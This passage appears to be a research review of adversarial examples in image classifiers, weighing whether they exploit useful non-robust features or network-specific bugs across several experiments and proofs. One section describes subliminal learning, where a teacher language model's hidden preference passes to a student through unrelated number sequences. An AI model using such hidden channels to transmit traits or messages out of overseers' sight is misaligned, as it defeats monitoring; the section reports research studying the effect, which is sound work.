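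A smaller experiment removed useful features. Wallace placed 32 random points in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network until it fitted all 32. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each direction to make adversarial examples, and trained a second network on them with the first network's wrong answers as labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. Since the labels were random, the second network could only have recovered them through the first network's decision boundary.

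### The reply from Engstrom and colleagues

As with the matched datasets, Engstrom and colleagues ruled out the idea that the new models were copying weights, because new models with other architectures had learned too. They had themselves proposed that the new models were copying features. They added that ordinary training could also count as distilling features from the people who labelled the images.

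They explained Wallace's result in the same way. A moderately accurate classifier might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so mislabel a horse on grass as a frog. A new model trained on such mistakes would learn the same association, which often holds for real frogs.

This can work even when every label is wrong. Suppose there are 100 frogs, 80 of them on green backgrounds, and 100 horses, 20 of them on green. A classifier that looks only at the background mislabels 20 horses as "frog" and 20 frogs as "horse". In these 40 images, the background perfectly predicts the classifier's label, and a new model that learned this rule would classify 80% of the 200 photographs correctly.

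The animal's shape also predicts the labels in this example, but in reverse, so a model that learned from shape would get every photograph wrong. With ten classes, shape predicts the wrong label less reliably, because a classifier may mistake horses for deer, dogs or frogs. Wallace's dataset is therefore between D_rand, where the wrong label is random, and D_det, where the original class determines it.

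A green background is a robust feature because a tiny change to the pixels cannot remove it. Wallace's method passes on whatever features the weak model uses, robust or not. His experiments therefore show that useful features can remain in a mislabelled dataset, but not whether those features are robust. D_det is more informative because a model that relied on its robust features would predict the wrong labels on the original test set.

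Engstrom and colleagues also questioned whether a network's predictions on one set of images determine its predictions on others. About d + 1 labelled points can be enough to recover a linear classifier with d inputs. A deep network can fit any labelling of its whole training set, so many different networks could fit every label in D_det and still classify ordinary photographs differently. They cited a failed attempt by Milli and colleagues to rebuild a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. This argument shows that recovery is not guaranteed, but it does not rule recovery out, because gradient descent finds some of the possible networks far more readily than others.

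### Do the two accounts make different predictions?

The answer depends on how much distillation is supposed to explain. In the strong version of the distillation explanation, a new model can recover an old one from enough of the old model's outputs, whatever the inputs are. The feature account makes a different prediction because it requires the images to contain useful features that match the labels.

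The evidence goes against the strong version of this idea. Besides the failure with random noise, Fowl and colleagues found that when images were labelled with a CIFAR-10 model's answers, new networks learned far less from house numbers than from attacked CIFAR-10 images. Nakkiran also built mislabelled images whose labels matched the reference model's answers, but a new model trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. The success with clothing and digits is consistent with these results, because edges and curves that help identify digits could also occur in pictures of clothing. The improvement after rescaling fits this explanation, since rescaling made the two kinds of image more alike.

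A modest version of the distillation explanation holds only that new models learn the features that the reference model uses. Ilyas and colleagues agree with that. No experiment could separate this view from the feature account, because distillation describes how the information reaches the new model, through a trained network's answers, while the feature account describes what the information is.

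The 32-point experiment shows that adversarial examples can pass on quirks of one network's training, such as how it fitted random labels, to a new network trained on them. The new network then does well on the same points, so the choice of test images matters. Ilyas and colleagues tested the D_det models on photographs that the reference model had never seen, where such quirks would not help.

Distillation still limits what D_rand and D_det can show. Every perturbation comes from a trained network, so the datasets can reveal only features that such a network already uses. CIFAR-10 may contain other predictive patterns that no reference model has learned.

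### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme case of information passing between models, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their main experiment. A language model, the teacher, is told to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on these continuations sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, even though the numbers contain no reference to cats.

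The effect was very strong when Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. The original model chose "cat" in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. After training on numbers from a copy of itself that favored cats, it chose "cat" in 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from an ordinary copy, chose "cat" in 2.9%. Abilities can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a more capable teacher's answers to general instructions.

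Cloud and colleagues also designed a version with images, which is easier to compare with D_det. The network has ten outputs for the digit classes and some auxiliary outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits. This training doesn't target the auxiliary outputs, but it changes them because both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to reproduce only the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a digit label.

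In Li and colleagues' version of this experiment, the student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly. A student with different initial weights scored 9.52%, about the same as guessing. The transfer depended on the shared layers, since training only those layers gave 73.11% accuracy and freezing them left the student at chance. Training on noise also worked better than training on real digit images.

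### Why the starting weights matter

A simplified calculation shows how a shared starting point can help. Suppose both networks start at weights θ₀ and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference,

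student's step ≈ η · JᵀJΔ

Δ · (student's step) ≈ η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer JΔ, and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues' theory also assumes a single training step from the shared weights, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, whereas real training takes many. Li and colleagues tracked the student through training and found that individual steps helped with digit classification only weakly and unevenly, but the help persisted and added up. When the initial weights were not shared, the help stayed near zero.

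This mechanism cannot explain the results from D_rand and D_det. The new models started from fresh random weights, and some had a different architecture from the reference model, yet they learned to classify photographs. Wallace's new networks also started from fresh weights.

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) complicates this contrast. It found that in the MNIST setting a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, and that what matters is whether the two networks have compatible output layers. One reason may be that the student never trains its class outputs. Even if its earlier layers learned something useful about digits, class outputs with unrelated random weights would give the wrong answers. A model trained on D_det doesn't have this problem, because it learns its class outputs from the labels.

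*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between language models that shared neither initial weights nor architecture. The paper counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any control student, and measured how much that probability had risen compared with a matched control. The table gives the results for Pythia, a family of small language models, and for transfer between Pythia and another family, OLMo.

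| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

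Transfer between different models is thus real but usually far weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. The instruction given to the teacher shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and the student learns to shift its own activations in the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers largely prevented the transfer. A direction that represents cats in one network doesn't necessarily represent anything in another.

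Some of the signal lies in simple properties of the data. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then replaced the numbers in an ordinary model's sequences with random draws at those frequencies. The artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Such a signal resembles a non-robust feature in that people would see no connection between the pattern and what the model learns from it. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), a researcher's blog post, compares subliminal learning with adversarial examples. Its hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that both may arise because networks store more features than they have activations, so unrelated features overlap.

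A teacher's number frequencies indicate a preference for cats only because of how that teacher represents cats and numbers. The features in D_det, by contrast, also help classify unaltered photographs, and networks with different weights and architectures can learn them.

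## Do all adversarial examples carry features of the data?

D_rand and D_det show that ordinary PGD perturbations contain patterns that help new networks classify photographs. Other adversarial examples might instead exploit a bug, meaning a flaw in one network's weights that corresponds to nothing in the data. Nakkiran argued that both kinds exist and that the search method determines which kind an attacker finds. His evidence was an attack that fools only the network it targets, and a simple dataset that has no fragile features but still produces a fragile network under standard training.

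### An attack that fools only one network

PGD changes an image in whatever way lowers the loss for the target class t, so it may add features of that class. Nakkiran gave the example of pushing a picture of a dog towards "airplane". Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so the attack may make the picture bluer. To avoid adding such features, his attack uses ten extra networks, f₁ to f₁₀, and minimises

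L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack and y is the correct class. The total is low only if f answers t while the other ten networks still answer y. Adding blue sky would help fool f but would also mislead the other networks, so it gains the attacker little.

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Nakkiran then tested the attacked images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. The table shows how often each network predicted the target class.

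| Attack | Attacked network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |

The attack succeeded almost as often as PGD, so nearly every image has a bug of this kind nearby. But the attack's ℓ2 budget was five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used, so these results do not show how common such bugs are within the smaller budget.

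### Training on the non-transferring examples

Nakkiran also built D_det with his own attack. The table compares networks trained on that version with networks trained on his PGD versions. The shifted label is the class after the visible object's own, and it is the label that object had in training.

| Attack used to build D_det | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
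| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned to recognise the visible object and output the next class. Under ℓ∞, even networks trained on ordinary PGD examples favoured the next class, but they gave nearly ten times as many correct answers as those trained on the non-transferring examples.

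The very low scores have a second possible cause. Nakkiran's loss also rewards changes that make the other ten networks more certain of the original class y, so the attack may add fragile features of that class. In D_det, those features would appear with the label y + 1 and further train the network to answer y + 1 for images of class y. D_rand avoids this problem because its labels are random. Training on the version of D_rand that Crawford and colleagues built with Nakkiran's loss gave only 11.3% accuracy, close to guessing, so the perturbations contained almost nothing useful about the target class.

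Adding a third coordinate to the two-feature example shows how such an attack works. Suppose x3 is 0 in all the data. Training then never changes the weight on x3, so each network keeps its random initial value. Let f compute

h = 0.8·x1 + 10·x2 + 20·x3

and let the other networks have the same weights on x1 and x2, with weights on x3 that average to zero. For an input (1, 0.1, 0) with label +1 and target −1, the simple loss turns Nakkiran's objective into

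(0.8·x1 + 10·x2 + 20·x3) − (0.8·x1 + 10·x2) = 20·x3

The shared features cancel, so the attack changes only x3. With a budget of 0.2, the attack produces (1, 0.1, −0.2), and f's score falls from 1.8 to −2.2. The other networks' average score stays at 1.8. PGD would also have changed x1 and x2, misleading the other networks too.

In a D_det built this way, x3 always matches the new label, while x1 and x2 point to the original class. A new model can learn to use x3, but x3 is 0 in every ordinary input. On those inputs the model has only x1 and x2 to use, and it has learned them with the wrong signs, so it misclassifies every input.

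### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's second argument uses a dataset of CIFAR-sized images that are almost entirely black or almost entirely white. Each image x has a label Y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and

x = η · (Y + u)

where u is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, drawn separately for every number in the image. The factor η is usually 1, but with probability 0.1 it is −1, which swaps black and white while leaving the label unchanged. About one image in ten therefore has the wrong label.

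A simple robust classifier for these images adds up all the numbers in the image and takes the sign. Every number is at least 0.9 away from zero, so no ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.9 can reverse the answer. It always identifies the colour correctly, so its answer differs from the label wherever the label is wrong.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was still robust after one pass over the data, but by the time it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its prediction on almost every test image.

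The fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. Only the pixel noise distinguishes a white image labelled "black" from other white images, so the network had to use that noise to fit the label. The noise does not help classify new images, so the network had not learned a useful feature. Nakkiran suggested that fitting these labels forces the network's output to change sharply between nearby inputs.

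Some of this fragility is unavoidable for any classifier that fits the labels. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel value, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.2 can turn any white test image into a mislabelled white training image, which the classifier gets wrong. The ResNet-18 failed under changes a twentieth of that size, so the rest of its fragility must come from how it fitted the noise.

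### Wrong labels in real datasets

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) found mislabelled training images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks usually fit such labels without losing much clean accuracy, but networks trained to fit more wrong labels were easier to attack. Adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of the mislabelled images and some unusual but correctly labelled ones.

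Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general version of the argument about the squares. Take a region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls needed to cover it, each with a radius of half the attacker's budget. If a fraction η of the training labels are wrong at random and the number of training images is at least

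(8N / μη) · log(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that fits all the labels is open to attack on at least μ/4 of the data. With enough images, most of the well-filled balls contain a mislabelled one, and any two points in the same ball are within the attacker's budget of each other.

For the squares and a budget of 0.2, one ball covers all the white images and another covers all the black ones, so N = 2. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 960 training images. Real images are spread over far more of the space. Paleka and Sanyal estimated that a simple application of the theorem to MNIST would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ images, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that the bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions about the data or the classifier. The strong effect in practice must therefore depend on properties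 of the data or the classifier, including how networks fit noise.

Wrong labels thus cause bugs, but their effect is probably limited in ordinary datasets. Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling mistakes did less harm than random ones at the same rate, and Sanyal and colleagues found that removing the wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust.

### What the original claim was

In their introduction, Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability directly to models' sensitivity to features that generalise well. Many readers took this to mean that every adversarial example uses such features. In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues said they had not meant this. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist and are at least partly responsible for adversarial vulnerability. A footnote in the revised paper allows for other causes and cites Nakkiran's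 attack as an example.

On this narrower reading, the two sides largely agree. Nakkiran accepted the D_det result. He was sceptical at first, as Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reported in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, but found the effect easy to reproduce with many different settings. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the squares show overfitting can cause fragility, but added that fixing every bug would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

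They also used Nakkiran's results to support their account of transfer. His examples did not transfer, and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. The examples fell on the trend line from the earlier comparison of five architectures.

The narrower claim is well supported, but it does not predict how much of the vulnerability comes from features rather than bugs. If bugs caused nearly all the vulnerability, better training methods might remove most adversarial examples without changing which features networks use.

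### Measuring how many attacks use shared features

Crawford and colleagues estimated how many adversarial examples carry features of the data by checking whether an attack on one network also changes the predictions of copies of that network. For each attacked network, they trained four copies with the same architecture, data and settings but different random weights. If an attack changes a feature of the data, the copies' predictions should change too. If those predictions barely change, Crawford and colleagues call the example an adversarial bug.

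They measured the response with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two lists of class probabilities, p and q. If m is their average,

JS(p, q) = √( ½·Σ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½·Σ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ) )

where the sums run over the classes. The distance is zero when the lists are identical and largest when they give no probability to the same class.

Networks that are generally more confident produce larger distances, so Crawford and colleagues divided by a typical distance between real images:

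score = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / D(y, t)

Here F is the average prediction of the copies, x is the original image and x′ is the attacked one. D(y, t) is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the copies' predictions for an unaltered image of the original class y and for an unaltered image of t, the class that the attack produced. A score of 1 means the attack changed the copies' predictions as much as replacing a cat photograph with a frog photograph would. A score near 0 means the attack hardly changed them.

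Suppose there are two classes, and the copies normally give the correct class a probability of 99%. An attack that lowers this to 98% scores about 0.04, one that lowers it to 95% scores about 0.11, and one that lowers it to 50% scores about 0.55. A score below 0.05 therefore means that the copies barely responded to the attack, but a score above 0.1 does not mean that the attack fooled them.

Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget to attack ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They scored only the attacks that succeeded.

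| Budget | Standard network: robust accuracy | Standard network: attacks scoring below 0.05 | Adversarially trained network: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network: attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 18.1% |
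| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 2.3% |

The share of successful attacks on the standard network that barely affected the copies fell from about half at the smallest budget to almost none at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues concluded that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that PGD tends to alter features when the budget is large enough.

Bugs still exist at larger budgets, even though the percentage falls. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and at 8/255 Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for nearly every image. The scores describe only the examples that PGD ends with. PGD keeps lowering the loss after it has fooled the network, so with a larger budget it can go past a bug and add features of the target class.

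Percentages of successful attacks also don't show how many images are affected. At 1/255, low-scoring attacks fooled the standard network on roughly 14% of all test images. This rose to about 29% at 3/255 because far more attacks succeeded. Low-scoring attacks fooled the adversarially trained network on only about 7% of images, even at 8/255. Adversarial training thus seems to protect against bugs as well as discourage the use of fragile features.

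The pattern was similar on SVHN, the house-number dataset. For a standard ResNet-18, the share of attacks scoring below 0.05 fell from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

### Do attacks survive flips and crops?

Crawford and colleagues tested the distinction with a method that does not depend on the copies. They had trained the network with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which encourages it to rely on features that survive such changes, so an attack that uses those features should survive the same changes.

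One set of adversarial examples was made with ordinary PGD and the other with Nakkiran's loss. Both sets used an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and had the same random changes applied to them.

| Attack | Keeps the target label after the changes | Returns to the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's loss | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Most of the examples that did not transfer stopped fooling the network after a slight shift or change in colour, and the network then recognised the original object. This fits the idea that the attack left the features of the original class in place and relied on a precise arrangement of pixels.

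Part of the difference may come from how confidently the network misclassifies each attack's examples. Ordinary PGD can use its whole perturbation budget to raise confidence in the target class, while Nakkiran's loss also has to keep other networks predicting the original class. If the examples made with Nakkiran's loss lie closer to the boundary between the classes, almost any disturbance could stop them from fooling the network. Comparing examples that the network misclassifies with equal confidence would test this explanation.

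### Sharpness-aware training

The loss also changes differently around the two kinds of example. Crawford and colleagues moved attacked images in random directions and plotted the loss for the target class. Around bugs, the loss rose steeply on all sides, so a small random change could undo the attack. Around examples that changed shared features, the loss curved about as gently as it does around ordinary photographs.

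This led them to try sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It minimises

E[ max over ‖v‖ < r of L(w + v, x, y) ]

where w is the network's weights, v is a change to them and r limits its size. Adversarial training has the same form but changes the image instead of the weights. Because of this similarity, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) suggested that SAM might also encourage networks to learn more robust features.

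Crawford and colleagues tested that suggestion by measuring how large a change is needed to alter the features a network shares with its copies. They searched for the smallest change that fooled the network, but used the copies to choose the direction of each step, so that the search would follow shared features instead of flaws in one network.

| Training | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Attacks at 1/255 scoring below 0.05 | Average ℓ∞ change to alter shared features | Average ℓ2 change to alter shared features |
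|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5% | 51.4% | 0.013 | 0.38 |
| SAM | 79.1% | 9.2% | 0.013 | 0.38 |
| Adversarial | – | – | 0.051 | 1.61 |

SAM made the network more robust to very small attacks and removed most of the low-scoring examples, but it did not make the shared features harder to alter, whereas adversarial training made them about four times as hard to alter. SAM raised robust accuracy by 12.6 points, close to the estimated fall in the share of test images that low-scoring attacks fooled, from about 14% to between 1% and 2%. These results suggest that SAM mainly removes bugs.

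Removing bugs does little against slightly larger attacks. The SAM network's robust accuracy was only 7.5% at 3/255 (0.012), which is close to the average change needed to alter shared features. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' point that much of the vulnerability remains after bugs are fixed. The average ℓ2 change needed to alter shared features, 0.38, is also below the budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used to build D_rand and D_det, so many of their perturbations could have been large enough to alter those features.

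### Are features whatever trained copies share?

These estimates assume that independently trained copies learn the same features and have different bugs. Crawford and colleagues based this assumption on findings such as those in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022), which compared the predictions of separately trained networks at many points on planes that each pass through three CIFAR-10 images. Two ResNet-18s predicted the same class at 83.74% of the points. Convolutional networks with different designs also divided up the space in similar ways, while other kinds of network divided it differently.

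This is only partial support, because the networks still disagreed at about one point in six, and the planes ran between natural images instead of in the directions that attacks take. Crawford and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs. They also expected bugs and features to lie on a continuous scale, with some attacks using both.

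Copies could share a flaw that is not a useful feature. They train on the same images, and fitting any that are mislabeled may make them fragile in similar places. An attack on that weakness could transfer and score highly without changing anything that predicts the labels of new photographs. Similarity between copies also complicates the SAM result, because Crawford and colleagues trained the comparison copies with SAM too. Somepalli and colleagues found that SAM raised the agreement between ResNet-18s to 87.22%, so some attacks may have scored higher because the copies were more alike. The gain in robust accuracy does not depend on the copies, so it is better evidence that SAM removed real weaknesses.

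Networks may also use the same feature in different ways. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) separated cases where a second network makes the same mistake as the attacked one from those where it makes a different mistake. They found evidence that different mistakes occur when the two networks use the same non-robust features differently. Counting only the intended wrong label as transfer would therefore miss some shared features. The Jensen–Shannon score avoids this problem because it measures any change in the copies' predictions.

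The opposite error is to mistake a useful feature for a bug because the copies did not learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, argued that networks should often miss useful features. A network can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, and once one of these fits most of the training images, further training does little to make the network learn the others. In their theoretical model, each class has two features, and random initial weights determine which one a network learns. Averaging the predictions of ten ResNet-34s raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 71.66% to 76.85%, as one would expect if each network had missed some useful features.

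If each copy has an even chance of learning a feature, none of the four copies will learn it about 6% of the time. If each has only a one in ten chance, four copies will all miss it 66% of the time, and ten copies 35%. When every copy misses the feature, an attack on it would look like a bug even though the feature helps classify new photographs. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has activations, could make bugs and features even harder to tell apart if each copy overlaps the same features differently.

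Training new networks on the examples is a more direct test than transfer. If a perturbation contains a useful feature that few networks normally learn, a new network can still learn that feature when it predicts the training labels. Nakkiran's examples failed this test, with D_rand accuracy close to chance, which is good evidence that they are mostly bugs. Crawford and colleagues did not report the same test for the low-scoring PGD examples at 1/255. The 51.4% is therefore only the share of successful attacks that barely affected the copies, and some of those attacks may still use features that the copies had not learned.

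## What mathematical accounts explain the results?

Whether an attack exploits a feature or a bug depends on what counts as a feature, and the 2019 definition is broad enough to include any function of an image.

### Do the definitions pick out the right features?

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at features that are weighted sums of the pixels, f(x) = a·x / s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. For an ℓ2 budget of ε,

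usefulness under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖₂ / s

The second term measures fragility. It is large when the images vary little along direction a, because a small change then covers many standard deviations.

Goh computed both terms for frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10, using the main directions of variation in the images as features. The fine-grained directions were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single direction was both clearly useful and non-robust. Goh then built useful, non-robust features by combining directions in two ways.

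One way to build a useful but fragile feature is to add up many weak, fragile directions. If 100 uncorrelated directions have equal variance and a usefulness of 0.05 each, their sum has a usefulness of 0.5 and is exactly as fragile as each of them. Ilyas and colleagues had something close to this in mind.

The other construction contaminates a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. In the earlier two-feature example, the robust coordinate x1 has a usefulness of 0.8. Let z be an extra coordinate of random noise, unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature

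f = (x1 + 100·z) / √2

has a usefulness of about 0.57. An attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.2 can shift 100·z by 20, which lowers the average agreement to about −14. By the definition, f is a useful, non-robust feature, yet its useful part is robust and its fragile part is useless.

Goh acknowledged that the D_det results rule out this kind of feature as the explanation, because learning the noise would not help a new model classify ordinary inputs.

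Nakkiran objected more broadly that the definition is "vacuous" because every dataset has non-robust features under it, so we learn nothing about a dataset by finding one. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data. In the two-feature example, x2 is always exactly 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose a feature f′ equals x1 when x2 has one of those values, and −x1 otherwise. It matches x1 on every real input, but an attacker can reverse it by changing x2 by 0.001. Nakkiran wanted a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, but knew of no satisfactory one.

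Features like f′ cannot explain the D_det results either. A new model could learn from them only how to treat inputs that never occur in the ordinary data, which would not help it classify photographs. But the definition is still flawed. Engstrom and colleagues did not address this criticism in their reply to Nakkiran, though they told Goh that finding a more precise definition was an important direction for future work. The case for useful non-robust features therefore depends on the experiments, which support a stronger claim than can be stated with the definition.

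### Two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple problem in which they could calculate vulnerability exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ and covariance Σ. The two classes therefore form clouds of the same shape around μ and −μ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the data most probable, and then classifies x by

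sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

If Σ is diagonal, this rule divides each coordinate of μ by that coordinate's variance. A coordinate that varies little within a class can get a large weight, because even a small difference between the class means is informative. The classifier is vulnerable because it measures distance relative to the spread of the data, while the attacker's ℓ2 budget treats all coordinates alike.

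The first theorem calculates the effect for an attacker who maximises the learner's loss minus a penalty on the size of the change. If C sets the strength of the penalty and d is the number of coordinates, the attack raises the loss by

tr[ ( I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a diagonal covariance, a coordinate with variance σ contributes (C·σ / (C·σ − 1))² to that sum. The table gives two cases with C = 4 and the same total variance.

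| Covariance | First coordinate's term | Second coordinate's term | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| diag(1.5, 0.5) | 1.44 | 4.00 | 3.44 |

Making the variances unequal more than doubles the rise in loss, and nearly all of that rise comes from the low-variance coordinate. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, equal variances minimise the rise in loss. The printed theorem penalises the norm of the change, but the derivation uses the squared norm, and the formula is correct only for the squared norm.

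The loss in this theorem measures how improbable an input is under its own class, so the best attack pushes each input further from its own class mean, not necessarily towards the other class. The theorem therefore shows which directions are sensitive but does not give the classifier's error rate.

The second theorem says that adversarial training learns the correct class means but overestimates the variances, and that the overestimate is proportionally largest where the true variance is small. For a coordinate with true variance σ, the learned variance is

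σ/2 + 1/λ + √( σ/λ + σ²/4 )

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With no attack, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives σ. At λ = 2, which corresponds to changes with a typical size of about 0.54, variances of 1.5 and 0.5 become 2.40 and 1.31. Their ratio falls from 3 to 1.83, so the classifier relies less on the low-variance coordinate, although that coordinate remains useful. The theorem holds for small budgets. Its proof limits the average size of the attacker's changes instead of the size of each one, but the difference disappears as the number of coordinates grows.

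A third theorem concerns gradients. Tsipras and colleagues had observed that people find the gradients of robust networks more meaningful than those of standard networks. In the Gaussian model, the gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, and its largest possible angle to the line between the class means depends on the ratio of the variances. In the example above, adversarial training reduces that angle from 30 to about 17 degrees.

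The model shows that useful but fragile features can come from the shape of the data, even when the learner knows the distribution perfectly, though it does not establish that photographs have this shape. Goh's plot suggests that they differ, because each low-variance direction of the CIFAR-10 images predicted little on its own, so a classifier would have to combine many of them.

### Why training on perturbations can work

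The Gaussian model explains why a classifier is fragile, but not why a new network can learn real classes from that classifier's adversarial examples. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gave the first proof that this can happen.

A simplified classifier shows the main idea. Take two classes and give each image xₙ a random label tₙ, either +1 or −1. Then add a perturbation ε·tₙ·u, where u is a direction of length 1 that the reference model associates with class +1. Suppose the new model's weights are the average of each input multiplied by its label. Since tₙ² = 1, they equal

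average of tₙ·(xₙ + ε·tₙ·u) = average of tₙ·xₙ + ε·u

The perturbations all add up in the same direction, while the images have random signs and mostly cancel. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of at most about 55, so what remains after averaging 50,000 images has a typical length of at most 55/√50,000, or about 0.25. With ε = 0.5, the perturbation term is at least twice as long, so the new model has mostly learned u, the direction that the reference model uses.

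Kumano and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. They assumed two classes, unlimited training time, and training images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their inner products are close to zero. Earlier work had shown that such a network classifies an input z by the sign of

f(z) = sum over n of λₙ · yₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where each λₙ is a positive weight and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ is an inner product. An attack on this rule moves an image along the sum of λₙ·yₙ·xₙ. The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. It may look like noise, but it contains information about the whole training set.

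The new network's decision rule then has two terms, one from the mislabelled images and one proportional to f(z). With random labels and enough images and pixels, the second term dominates for most test inputs, so the two networks agree on them. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and are unrelated to most others.

The orthogonality assumption fails for real photographs. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, it would require the inner product of any two images to be at most about 1/150,000 of their squared length. No set of 50,000 vectors with 3,072 coordinates can meet that condition. The assumption also forces the perturbation to shrink as the dataset grows.

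A second proof, in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes both restrictions and instead requires the hidden layer to be very wide. Each weight in such a network barely moves during training, which makes the network's behaviour much easier to calculate. This is called lazy training.

| | First proof | Second proof | Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments |
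|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Nearly orthogonal | Any | Photographs |
| Classes | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Network | One hidden layer, any width | One very wide hidden layer | ResNet-50 |
| Attack | Directly on the decision boundary | One gradient step | 100 PGD steps |
| Perturbation size | Shrinks as the dataset grows | Any | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any | Finite |

For the simplest loss, the perturbation of an image xₙ points along

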